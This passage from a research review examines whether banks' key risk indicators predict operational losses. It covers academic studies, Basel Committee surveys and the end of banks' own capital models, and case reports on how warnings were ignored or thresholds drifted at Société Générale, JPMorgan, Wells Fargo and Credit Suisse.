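Other researchers have looked for characteristics that make a bank more likely to suffer losses. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011), in *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, studied publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and traced most of them to a breakdown of internal control. The firms that suffered losses tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk and more defences against takeover. Their chief executives tended to hold more stock options and receive larger bonuses relative to salary.

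The sample contained 925 losses at 176 firms, about five per firm over 26 years. The 38 banks in the Federal Reserve data reported more than 300,000 losses in 18 years, so the losses that become public are only a small and unusual fraction of the total. Some traits in the study may therefore help predict which losses become public, as well as which firms have losses.

The traits associated with losses may differ between countries. In *Business Environmental Determinants of Operational Risk in German Speaking Countries*, Prokop and Pakhchanyan used public data from Germany, Austria, Switzerland and Liechtenstein to test many of the same traits as earlier studies. Larger firms again had larger losses, but most of the other traits that earlier studies had found significant were not significant here. They doubt that those earlier findings generalise.

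Studies of growth and complexity have stronger designs. In *Haste Makes Waste*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov found that faster-growing American banks lose more per dollar of assets and have more extreme losses. Poor management could cause both fast growth and losses, so they also looked at what happened around mergers and acquisitions and used instrumental variables to isolate changes in growth that had other causes. Both methods gave consistent results. Banks that had grown faster also did worse during the global financial crisis.

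*Business complexity and risk management* (Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang) uses a change in the law as a natural experiment. Between 1996 and 1999, American regulators relaxed limits on what banks could do outside ordinary banking. Operational risk then rose more at banks that the old limits had held back than at other banks or at financial firms that the limits had never covered, as we would expect if complexity causes losses. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between complexity and losses, because the banks did not choose when the law would change.

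Banks that treat their staff well and manage their risks well also seem to have lower losses. *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk* (Curti, Fauver and Mihov, 2023) found that banks with more socially responsible workforce policies lost less per dollar of assets and had fewer severe losses. *A few rotten apples* (Anand, Kushwaha and Jayadev, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Abdymomunov and Mihov in which banks with better risk management before the financial crisis had lower losses during and after it. Good risk management may reduce losses even if ratings of it don't improve forecasts, because a bank's past losses may already reflect it. This could reconcile the 2019 finding with the poor performance of the Federal Reserve's ratings in Curti and Migueis's work.

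Economic conditions can also give some warning. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks around the world from 2002 to 2017, using data that banks share anonymously through the ORX consortium. When credit rose above its long-run trend, losses tended to rise over the next two years. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap was followed by losses, relative to income, that were about 8% higher after one year and 9% higher after two.

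These traits could help a supervisor decide which banks to inspect first or how much capital a bank needs. They are much less useful as triggers, because a bank can be large, complex and fast-growing for a decade, so a manager can't use those traits to decide when to call a counterparty.

### Why the number of losses is easier to forecast than the amount

Most of the money a bank loses comes from a few very large losses. Anand and colleagues obtained records of 3,341 operational losses at a large government-owned bank in India from 2007 to 2020. The ten largest losses, 0.3% of the number recorded, made up 37% of the money lost. The largest 100 made up 81%, and the largest 6% or so made up nearly 95%.

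The ten largest losses were on average about 640 times as big as the average loss outside the top 100. Forecasting the total therefore depends mostly on predicting the few largest losses, and a forecaster could be wrong about hundreds of ordinary losses and still get the total about right.

The bank's figures also show how much variation to expect from chance alone. If losses arrived independently and the underlying risk never changed, the bank would have about 240 losses a year, and that number would typically vary by about 6% from year to year. The total amount lost would vary by almost half, depending on how many of the giant losses fell in each year. A 20% rise in the number of losses would therefore be a clear sign that something had changed, but the same rise in the total amount could easily be due to chance.

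More data may not solve this problem. Anand and colleagues found that the losses fit a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They estimated its exponent at 1.34. A power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average, so the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record grows to include new, very large losses. A real bank's losses are limited, so their average is finite, but a decade or two of records may be far too short to estimate it reliably.

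Economic conditions also predicted the number of losses better than their size in the international data. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the credit gap was linked to more frequent losses but not to larger ones. Among American banks, however, Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov (2020) found in *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment* that both the frequency and the severity of extreme losses rise in bad economic conditions.

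The number of losses can also mislead if the mix of loss types changes. ORX's *Fraud drives frequency in operational risk losses* describes an increase in the number of reported losses in 2022 that came partly from outsiders committing more low-value fraud. The total amount lost did not rise proportionately. A bank that relied on the overall count could have concluded that it was at greater risk of a huge loss, when it had mainly suffered more small frauds. Counting each type of loss separately would reduce this problem.

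Anand and colleagues found that when the bank had more bad loans in one year, its largest operational losses tended to be higher the next year. But the bank often records a default as fraud if the borrower has diverted the money or secretly sold the collateral, so the bad loan and the later operational loss may be the same event recorded twice. The study also has little data on bad loans. It contains 2,197 yearly observations of individual branches, but the bad-loan figure is for the whole bank, so it takes only about thirteen different values.

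### How late discovery distorts the lead time

A loss has at least three dates: when the event occurred, when staff discovered it and when the bank entered it in its accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues measured the average number of days between these dates.

| Type of loss | Occurrence to discovery | Discovery to accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
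| Improper business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| Technology failures | 77 | 63 | 139 |
| Processing errors | 254 | 143 | 397 |
| All losses | 251 | 184 | 435 |

The gaps are longest where people have something to hide or where lawyers are involved. The time to discovery also varies by region, from 146 days in North America to 486 in Eastern Europe.

An indicator's lead time depends heavily on whether a researcher measures it against the date an incident began or the date it was discovered. Suppose a trader begins to hide losses on day 0, the count of cancelled trades turns red on day 100, and the bank discovers the fraud on day 299. The indicator turned red 199 days before the bank discovered the fraud, but 100 days after the fraud began.

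Both figures can be useful. If a fraud grows over time, a warning on day 100 could still prevent most of the damage, so the 199 days matter. But if the aim is to stop the fraud from starting, the indicator failed. For a single mistaken payment, a warning after the event may help the bank recover the money, but it cannot prevent the mistake.

The same doubt applies to the six-month lead in the Korean study. Kim and Won do not say which date they used for losses. If they used the date when losses were discovered or entered in the accounts, their index may have risen at about the time the errors and frauds occurred, six months before the losses were recorded. Such an index would be valuable for detecting problems early, but it would not forecast them. The link between credit booms and later losses has a similar explanation. Aldasoro and colleagues dated those losses by when banks entered them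 in their accounts, and they argue that the misconduct itself took place during the boom.

Late discovery can also make a good indicator look bad. Suppose a bank checks its warnings six months after the events they were meant to predict. If events take an average of 251 days to discover, and the chance of discovery stays constant over time, staff will have found only about 52% of them by then. For improper business practices, which take an average of 566 days to discover, the share is about 28%. The bank would wrongly count correct warnings of the undiscovered events as false alarms. Aldasoro and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out the most recent data because they knew it was incomplete.

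Forecasts based on past losses have a related weakness, because at the end of a quarter a bank does not yet know about every loss that has occurred. The main results in the journal version of Curti and Migueis's work date losses by when they occurred, so a bank could not have made exactly those forecasts at the time. They repeated the analysis using the dates on which losses entered the accounts. The number of past losses remained a strong predictor, and a 1% increase in that number was associated with about 0.80% higher losses. They did not test this finding on years outside the data used to fit the model.

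### How little newer work there is

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Kim and Won's test with more banks or a longer period. Recent research has added detail about losses but has not shown whether KRIs predict them.

*Operational risk patterns in New Zealand banking* analyses more than 5,000 incidents at one large bank between 2007 and 2023. Human factors, such as poor training and skipped procedures, accounted for more than half of the incidents, but human errors tended to be less severe. These findings could help a bank decide what to measure, but the study does not compare any indicator with later incidents. It describes operational risk as a "data-scarce domain".

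ORX still publishes yearly totals, and recent figures can change. It first reported 76,620 losses for 2022. A year later, *Global banks report lowest financial losses in a decade* put the 2022 figure at 79,307, about 3.5% higher. Late discovery could explain the increase, but so could corrections or new members. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* notes that senior risk officers had become more worried while recorded losses had fallen. It suggests that greater awareness and better risk management may have reduced the losses. But the officers may also have been worried about losses that banks had not yet discovered.

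Much of the data for a better test already exists. ORX's database contains more than one million losses and includes the dates when they occurred and were discovered. Researchers would need to match these losses with each bank's KRI readings, use the thresholds that the bank had set at the time, and check whether the KRIs improve on a forecast from past losses alone. The main obstacles are that the readings are confidential and that, as the Korean survey found, banks define their indicators differently.

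## Surveys and supervisory reviews: how banks chose and used their indicators

The international capital rules known as Basel II gave large banks a financial reason to find out whether their indicators tracked losses. The rules required banks, for the first time, to hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) against operational risk. A bank could calculate the amount as a share of its income or, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). Basel II left the choice of model to each bank. According to the Risk.net article *Adios AMA*, prescribing one method would have meant "picking a winner" in a field that was still new.

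Most of the models worked in broadly the same way. Each bank estimated how many losses it would have in a year and, separately, how large each might be. It combined the two estimates into a range of possible annual totals, then held enough capital to cover all but the worst year in 1,000.

No bank has 1,000 years of records, so Basel II required four inputs: the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, scenarios in which staff estimate the cost of rare disasters, and "business environment and internal control factors". The last input was meant to make the model respond to changes before they showed up in losses. It covered factors such as rapid growth, staff turnover, audit findings and system downtime, which banks often measured with KRIs.

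### How little the indicators counted

In 2008 the Basel Committee surveyed 42 banks that used the AMA or were seriously preparing to. Its *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) reports how much each input contributed directly to the banks' capital.

| Input | Banks that gave it direct weight | Median contribution at those banks |
|---|---|---|
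| Scenarios | 31 | 55% |
| Losses at other banks | 17 | 37% |
| The bank's own losses | 32 | 31% |
| Business environment and internal control factors | 10 | 11% |

The medians add up to more than 100% because each covers a different group of banks. The 11% is the median for only the ten banks that gave the factors any direct weight. The other 26 of the 36 banks that supplied figures gave them none, so the median for all 36 was zero. Ten may also be an overcount, since only six banks reported, in answer to another question, that the factors changed their total capital.

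KRIs were only part of this input. Nineteen banks used key risk or performance indicators in their capital calculations, directly or indirectly, while 32 used self-assessments, in which business units rate their own risks and controls. But KRIs may have had influence not counted in the 11%, because many banks used the factors to inform their scenarios, and scenarios had the largest median weight.

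The Basel Committee says banks found the factors hard to model because, unlike the other three inputs, they are not amounts of money. If staff turnover rises from 10% to 15%, for example, a bank has to decide, mostly by judgement, how much that adds to the losses of the worst year in 1,000. Basel II also required banks to check the factors against actual losses over time. In 2006 few banks could justify the effect they gave the factors. By 2008 every bank was using them in some way, but the Committee still saw difficulties.

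This is weak evidence against the claim that KRIs forecast losses. A bank with a proven indicator could have put it in its model and might have needed less capital when the indicator improved, but few banks managed this. But an indicator could forecast ordinary losses well and still reveal little about a year so bad that it happens once in 1,000 years.

Banks used KRIs much more outside the models. Thirty-four of the 42 banks used key risk or performance indicators to manage risk, and most of those updated them at least quarterly. Self-assessments were more common, but many banks updated them only once a year.

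### Thresholds that few banks reviewed

Six years later, the Basel Committee asked 60 systemically important banks in 20 jurisdictions to rate their own risk management in a 180-question survey. Supervisors did not check the answers on site. In the resulting *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), key risk and performance indicators received the lowest ratings of any operational risk tool. More than half of the banks had not fully introduced them in every business line. The true position may have been worse, because banks had little reason to underrate themselves to their supervisors.

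Banks also defined the indicators differently. Some made no distinction between risk indicators and performance indicators. Others used risk indicators to measure the danger before any safeguards and performance indicators to measure the safeguards, which is close to the distinction between KRIs and KCIs. Many banks had trouble combining figures from different divisions.

Many of the banks with indicators aimed to check them monthly or quarterly against thresholds, often coloured green, yellow and red. A significant number admitted that they needed to review the indicators and thresholds more regularly. Only half had fully set up processes to verify management controls and to track exceptions to approved limits. Without a record of exceptions, a bank can miss a kind of threshold drift in which managers excuse the same breach every month while the written limit stays the same.

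A few banks had no KRIs because they were not using the AMA and so did not need them for a capital model. The Basel Committee objected. It wanted banks to use such tools to complement the capital calculation, rather than adopt them only when the calculation required them.

### Why the Basel Committee withdrew the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee (2016) proposed abolishing the AMA. It called the modelling "unduly complex" and concluded that the approach had left some banks with too little capital. The models had also produced excessive variation in risk-weighted assets, the total against which regulators measure a bank's capital. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) attributes part of this variation to the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare. Reducing such variation was also a key aim of the final standard,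 the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017).

The 2008 survey had already shown how much the models differed. Thirteen of the 42 banks fitted a single statistical curve to the sizes of all their losses. Twelve joined two curves, one for ordinary losses and one for extreme ones, and the rest used other methods. Extreme losses are so rare that the choice of curve can greatly change the estimate for the worst year in 1,000.

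The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) gives some support to the complaint about too little capital. The typical AMA bank held operational risk capital equal to 10.8% of its gross income, compared with 12.8% at other banks, although AMA banks had more large losses for their size. The typical AMA bank held €16.9 million of this capital for each loss above €100,000 in a year, while the typical other bank held €28.9 million. The Committee cautions that AMA banks may have recorded their losses more completely, which would explain part of the gap.

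The replacement formula starts with a measure of the bank's size, taken from its financial statements, and adjusts it for the bank's past losses. It does not use KRIs, so two banks with the same accounts and past losses need the same capital, even if every indicator is green at one and red at the other.

Critics of the formula attacked this insensitivity. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, argued for keeping banks' own models but standardising how banks build them. They found the formula unstable, insensitive to risk and "super-additive", meaning that two banks can need more capital after merging than they did separately. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), a note by risk staff at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, found that the formula's results generally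 varied more between banks than those of models fitted to loss data. It also objected that the formula does not link a bank's capital requirement to what its managers do. Better controls should eventually lower the requirement by reducing the losses that the formula counts, so this objection is overstated, but the effect could take years.

The Committee's reasons for abolishing the AMA did not include a failure of KRIs to predict losses. KRIs also could not have caused much of the variation, because few banks gave them direct weight. The choice of curve and the reliance on scenarios are more likely causes. The withdrawal is therefore evidence against letting banks set their own capital with complex models, but the value of KRIs remains an open question.

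The formula uses past losses, which Curti and Migueis found to predict future losses better than ratings of risk management do. But the 2017 standard lets national regulators switch off the adjustment for past losses. The Institute of Operational Risk warned that this would turn the requirement into a tax that grows with the size of the bank. In the United Kingdom, the size-based part of the formula will drive the requirement from 2027, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*.

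Some modelling was expected to continue. The Risk.net article *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* describes banks adapting their models to estimate the extra capital they might need under Pillar 2, the part of the rules in which supervisors assess each bank individually.

### Choosing indicators from the data at hand

In *Causal analysis of operational risk for deriving effective key risk indicators*, Andersen, Häger and Vormeland (2016) offer an explanation for why many KRIs are poor. Banks have little guidance on which indicators work, so they typically pick from the figures they already have, then often add more indicators to make up for the lack of good ones.

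The Korean supervisor's survey found an average of 193 KRIs per bank, which fits this account. *Indicators*, a chapter in the textbook *Mastering Operational Risk*, describes firms trying to manage their business with several hundred. It attributes this to many firms applying the word "key" to the indicator, when it should describe the risk.

A bank that tracks many indicators will get many false alarms. If each of 193 indicators has a 5% chance of turning red in a month when nothing is wrong, the bank should expect about ten false alarms a month.

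Some guidance recommends starting with existing data. *How to Build Preventive Key Risk Indicators*, another Risk.net article, advises firms to "recycle what exists", because they already have many leading indicators under other names. Aryza's *Risks, Controls, KRIs & KCIs*, an extract from a practitioners' book, also recommends using existing management information, but suggests far fewer indicators, with one or two each for the likelihood and impact of a key risk and one for each control. Even Kim and Won required that banks' systems be able to supply their 30 indicators monthly. Starting with existing data is practical because, as one firm's head of operational risk told Risk.net in *Firms seek to improve use of key risk indicators*, thinking of an interesting indicator "doesn't mean your data will support it".

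ORX's *Reference Risk Indicator Library* (2023) draws on data from more than 50 banks and insurers, and ORX promotes it as a way for firms to compare their indicators with industry practice. But if most firms chose their indicators for convenience, matching them will not make a bank's own indicators better at predicting losses.

Andersen and colleagues propose starting from the causes of losses instead. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Observing one part of the network changes the probabilities of the other parts. The researchers found that frequent small events and rare disasters can share causes, which suggests two kinds of useful KRI. One measures a shared cause directly, and the other counts frequent events that strongly indicate a change in the chance of a disaster.

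Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's confirmation team is understaffed in 20% of quarters. Understaffing raises the chance of many late confirmations from 10% to 80%. It also raises the chance of a very large hidden loss from 0.4% to 2%, because fake trades go unchecked for longer. If the bank sees many late confirmations, the probability that the team is understaffed rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of a very large loss is about 1.5%. If it sees few, the chance of such a loss is about 0.5%. A very large loss is therefore about three times as likely in quarters with many late confirmations. It is five times as likely in understaffed quarters, so measuring understaffing directly would be more informative, but it may be harder to do reliably. An indicator unrelated to either understaffing or large losses would not change the estimate, however easy it was to collect.

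The method depends on the quality of the network, and for rare losses the network's probabilities often have to come from experts. It also depends on small and large losses having causes in common. The Basel Committee was more doubtful about this in 2009, when it described the two as "usually different in nature and statistical behavior". Whether they share causes probably varies with the type of loss. A typing error can produce a small loss or a huge one, so a count of small errors may be informative about large losses. But a bank that pays a large fine for misleading its customers may have had no run of small fines first.

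Even without a full network, a bank can ask why an indicator should change with a risk. The Risk.net article *Six steps for preventive KRIs* recommends starting from root causes such as conflicting priorities and unclear responsibilities. It also treats a failing control as a preventive KRI, since it makes a loss more likely.

### Indicators as management tools

Defenders of KRIs reply that banks use them mainly to run the business. In *Scaling op risk Management for SMIs*, Eric Holmquist values KRIs for making firms aware of risk and helping them respond to change. The Institute of Operational Risk likewise presents its updated guidance as support for managing operational risk.

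A survey at the end of 2014 found that KRIs were primary information in 68% of institutions' operational risk profile reports, according to the textbook chapter *Key Risk Indicators*. In a 2025 survey reported in Central Banking's *A third of central banks lack key risk indicators*, 15 of 43 central banks had no KRIs. Of the 27 that used them and answered a further question, 24 evaluated them periodically.

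These surveys show that institutions read and review their indicators, which gives some support to the claim that KRIs make firms more disciplined. They don't show whether a red reading changed a decision, or whether reviews tended to tighten or loosen thresholds. The 2014 Basel review gives some reason for doubt, since many banks had not fully set up a process for creating action plans and following them through.

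Supervisors still expect banks to monitor thresholds. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) list metrics among the tools that banks often use, and the Committee expects effective metrics to link clearly to particular risks and controls. A bank should document how it sets and monitors its thresholds, report breaches, and track approved exceptions and management overrides. The board should regularly review whether limits are appropriate, considering the bank's losses and how often it has breached the limits. A board could respond to frequent breaches by reducing the risk or by raising the limit, so its reasons for each change matter as much as the review.

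The passage on metrics omits Basel II's requirement that banks check such factors against their actual losses. The guidelines do suggest comparing losses with self-assessments, and a bank could easily compare losses with its KRIs too. But under the new formula, it no longer has to do so to justify its capital.

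## Case reports: bank failures in which the indicators had signalled

Managers' responses to a red indicator are easiest to see after a very large loss, when investigators read the emails and interview the staff. The investigators can often say who saw a warning and what that person decided. Société Générale, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse have all been investigated in this way, and at each bank staff had seen warnings for months or years.

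### Société Générale: 74 alerts about one trader

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets by one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. Kerviel's desk sold warrants, a kind of option, and hedged them. *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he began placing unauthorised bets on shares in 2005 and later moved to stock-market indices. The hidden bets passed €30 billion in 2007 and reached €49 billion in January 2008.

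Kerviel hid his real trades by entering fake ones that seemed to offset them. The inspectors found 947 of these fake trades. He gave many of them a start date well in the future, because staff did not ask the other side to confirm such trades until a few days before they began. By then he had cancelled them and entered new ones.

The desk had a €125 million limit on its net position, which is what remains after offsetting trades are subtracted. Kerviel's manager checked this limit properly, but the fake trades kept the net figure low. On 24 October 2007 the risk department reported that the desk was €10 million over the limit because Kerviel had not offset some of his bets on shares. Kerviel confirmed the breach, and his manager did not investigate the cause. A week later Kerviel's hidden bets on indices stood at €30 billion.

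The inspectors counted 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They counted any email exchange in which control staff had found an anomaly as an alert, so many of the 74 were not breaches of a preset threshold. They judged that 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and they could not link the other 10 to it.

| Control | Alerts | Direct link to the fraud | How staff dealt with them |
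|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk limits and stress tests | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring problems in recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Comparing the desk's results with the accounts | 13 | 12 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations, even improbable ones; managers who heard did not react |
| Comparing trades in different computer systems | 10 | 9 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations and did not tell their superiors |
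| Review of accounting balances | 7 | 0 | Checked only that internal data explained the balances |
| Checks on newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations and did not tell their superiors |
| Comparing the books of group companies | 5 | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Five other controls | 8 | 8 | Closed seven; the eighth exposed the fraud |

The risk limits and stress tests produced about a third of the alerts but only 2 of the 39 with a direct link. Comparisons between two sets of records were much more specific, because a fake trade tends to create a mismatch between them. But honest mistakes also create mismatches, and the inspectors do not say how many similar alerts the staff handled for other traders.

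The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow the procedures for controls that could have revealed the fraud. But the procedures required staff only to clear up discrepancies, not to check whether the trader's explanation was true. When someone questioned a fake trade, Kerviel cancelled or changed it, which removed the discrepancy and closed the alert. In seven cases he supported his story with a forged email. He also varied the types of fake trade, so he rarely had to deal with the same person twice, and no team saw the whole pattern.

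The accounting firm PwC (2008), which advised a special committee of the bank's board, reached a similar conclusion. It found that staff treated resolving a discrepancy as if it were the same as checking the explanation for it. It also found that the bank had no systematic way to collect warnings and pass them to someone senior enough to act. PwC relied on the inspectors' account of the fraud, so its report does not independently confirm the facts.

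Some warnings did reach managers. In April and May 2007, staff told the managers two and three levels above Kerviel about anomalies that he had not explained coherently. Neither manager reacted. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank twice. In one of its questions, it mentioned that Kerviel had taken two hours to buy 6,000 futures contracts on the German stock index, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance staff passed on Kerviel's explanations, and his manager did not pursue the matter.

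Of the 39 alerts with a direct link, 36 came before January 2008. Kerviel had closed his index bets by the end of December and was €1.5 billion in profit. Between 2 and 18 January, he built the position that caused the loss. The alerts therefore came up to 19 months before the loss, but after the fraud had started. If the bank had compared its alerts with its losses at the end of 2007, it would have counted all 36 as false alarms.

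The bank did not monitor cancelled or modified trades, and it had no limit on the nominal value of positions (their full size before offsetting). The inspectors believed such checks would probably have exposed the fraud. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) lists both among the controls the bank prioritised after the loss. A count of cancelled trades might not have caught Kerviel, however, since he knew how the controls worked and might have found another way to hide the fraud.

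### JPMorgan: a new model halves the reported risk

At Société Générale the official limit did not move. At JPMorgan, managers raised a limit and then changed the way they measured the risk.

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In early 2012 its London traders built a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in a March 2013 report that the portfolio's net size had grown from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

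One of the indicators was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank. In mid-January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed VaR over both limits. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. Meanwhile the investment office hurried to introduce a new VaR model.

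The new model took effect on 27 January, and the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The change moved the office from 39% over its limit to 31% under it. The traders had not reduced their positions, and they kept adding to them for almost two months.

The bank had legitimate reasons to replace the old model. Some staff thought it overstated the risk, and new capital rules were pushing banks to update their models. But the new model depended on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change should be calculated as 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. This error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. JPMorgan withdrew the model on 10 May,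 nearly four months after the first VaR breaches and on the same day it publicly disclosed the losses.

The investment office breached all five kinds of risk limit it used. By April its measure of sensitivity to small changes in credit prices was more than ten times the limit. At the end of February another measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, and a senior risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". The figure was very close to the final loss, but partly by luck, because the measure describes an extremely bad year and the traders changed the portfolio afterwards.

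The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. Traders, risk staff, senior managers and the bank's federal regulator all received reports of them, but none of the breaches led to a thorough review of the portfolio at the time. The total overstates how much useful warning there was, because about half of the breaches came in April, after the head of the office ordered the traders on 23 March to stop trading. By then the portfolio was too large for the bank to sell quickly without making the losses worse.

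### Wells Fargo: investigating only the extremes

Branch staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, committed thousands of small frauds. The bank set demanding targets for the number of accounts and cards each employee sold, and some employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not requested. Staff opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle the resulting investigations.

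The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by Wells Fargo's independent directors and the law firm Shearman & Sterling, draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents. The earliest indicator it describes is the bank's count of employees cheating on their sales figures. According to an internal memo from 2004, such cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The memo's author recommended reducing or dropping the sales targets, but the bank kept them.

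A second indicator was the share of new accounts that customers soon put money into. If an account stays empty, the customer may never have wanted it. This share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the targets became harder to meet, and recovered after the bank began to lower them. The measure was sensible and took little effort to track, and managers of the retail bank watched it for years.

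It is hard to give these indicators a single lead time. The 2004 memo came 12 years before the settlement, but customers were already being harmed when it was written. The count of cheating cases was therefore a leading indicator of the bank's penalty but a lagging indicator of the harm to customers.

The retail bank monitored its staff for suspicious patterns but set the threshold so high that it caught very few. In January 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, brought charges against five former executives. It alleged that the monitoring had flagged only the most extreme cases for investigation, roughly the top 0.01% and later the top 0.05%. Among 100,000 employees, those cut-offs would select 10 and 50 people.

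A threshold that selects a fixed share of staff also produces the same number of investigations even if misconduct doubles. Managers who look only at the number of cases opened will think the problem is small and stable. A threshold based on conduct, such as a given number of empty accounts per employee, would have produced more cases as cheating spread.

The board also received incomplete information. In 2015 managers told its risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people over sales practices. The board says it learned the true total, 5,300 over five years, only when the authorities announced the penalty in 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. The directors blamed the high-pressure sales culture and Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank. They accused her of ignoring that the abuse was systemic and obstructing the board's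 attempts to understand it, according to Financial Advisor's *Best Banker In America Blamed For Wells Fargo Sales Scandal*.

The directors had an interest in that conclusion. According to a background note by the California State Assembly, the four directors who oversaw the investigation included the chair and vice-chair of the board and the chair of its risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the report largely ignored the board's central role. This criticism mostly concerns who was to blame. The bank's own records show the rise in cheating cases, and a board trying to protect itself would have had little reason to exaggerate how early the warnings began.

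### Credit Suisse: a client far over its limit

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when its client Archegos Capital Management could not pay its debts. Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, made large bets on a few companies' shares through swaps. Under these contracts, the bank paid Archegos when the shares rose, and Archegos paid the bank when they fell. The bank held the shares as a hedge, so if they fell sharply and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear the loss. Its protection was margin, the collateral that Archegos deposited in advance.

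Credit Suisse's board commissioned the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the default of the bank's client Archegos, and published the firm's report in July 2021. The main indicator was potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if a client defaulted in bad market conditions. The limit for Archegos was $20 million. By the summer of 2020 the bank's potential exposure to Archegos was more than ten times that amount, and it was still far above the limit when Archegos defaulted about eight months later, in March 2021.

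Archegos also exceeded a second limit, based on what the bank would lose in a severe stock-market crash. Risk staff and the business side agreed to measure Archegos against a milder scenario they called a "bad week". This reduced the reported exposure without reducing Archegos's positions. The change was supposed to be temporary, to give Archegos time to come back within the limit.

Credit analysts reported these breaches, the managers of the business knew about them, and a committee that reviewed risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in early March 2021. The bank, which earned only about $16 million from the client in 2020, had earlier agreed to reduce the margin on Archegos's swaps to an average of about 7.5% of their value, so even a moderate fall in the shares could use up the collateral. The bank decided to ask for more margin, but Archegos put off the discussions,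 and the two were still negotiating when the shares collapsed.

Paul, Weiss found no fraud or illegal conduct by the bank's staff. The case is a cleaner test of escalation than Société Générale's because nobody at Credit Suisse had falsified the indicator and the warning reached people with the authority to act. They treated it as something to negotiate with a valued client, and did not set a date after which the bank would close the positions.

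### Five forms of threshold drift

Thresholds drifted at all four banks, in five different ways.

The simplest way to end a breach is to raise the limit, as JPMorgan did, from $125 million to $140 million. This leaves a written record that an auditor can easily find. A higher limit may be justified if the business has grown or the bank has better safeguards. It is suspicious when someone requests it during a breach and gives the breach as the reason.

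**Changing the model** is harder to see, because the limit stays the same while the measured risk falls. JPMorgan's new VaR model and Credit Suisse's milder scenario both lowered measured risk in this way. A bank can guard against this by running both the old and new measures for several months and reporting the results of each. If only the new measure is within the limit, someone independent of the business should have to explain the difference. An AI developer could take the same precaution when it replaces one capability test with another.

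A bank can also **narrow what counts as a breach**. Wells Fargo collected data on suspicious sales across its branches but investigated only a tiny fraction of the staff it could have questioned. An auditor can detect this with the number of people or trades at each stage, from the first statistical flag to the completed investigation. The auditor can also investigate a random sample of cases just below the cut-off for investigation. If misconduct is nearly as common there as above the cut-off, the cut-off is too high.

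**Standing exceptions** exempt one person or client from a rule on an ongoing basis. Kerviel's job did not include betting on the direction of the market, but his manager let him do it as long as he closed the bets by the end of the day. The inspectors found no formal record of any limit on these bets. When Kerviel began to keep some of them open overnight, he was extending a practice his manager had accepted. An exception with an expiry date, a maximum size and a named approver would have been less dangerous, since someone would have had to renew it.

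Finally, staff can **get used to breaches**. Société Générale's risk department explained one anomaly after another as a recording problem, because such problems were common. PwC found that traders on Kerviel's desk regularly exceeded their limits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. A review of a bank's policy alone will miss this problem, because neither the written limit nor the model has to change. The best evidence is how long breaches stay open and how often staff give the same explanation.

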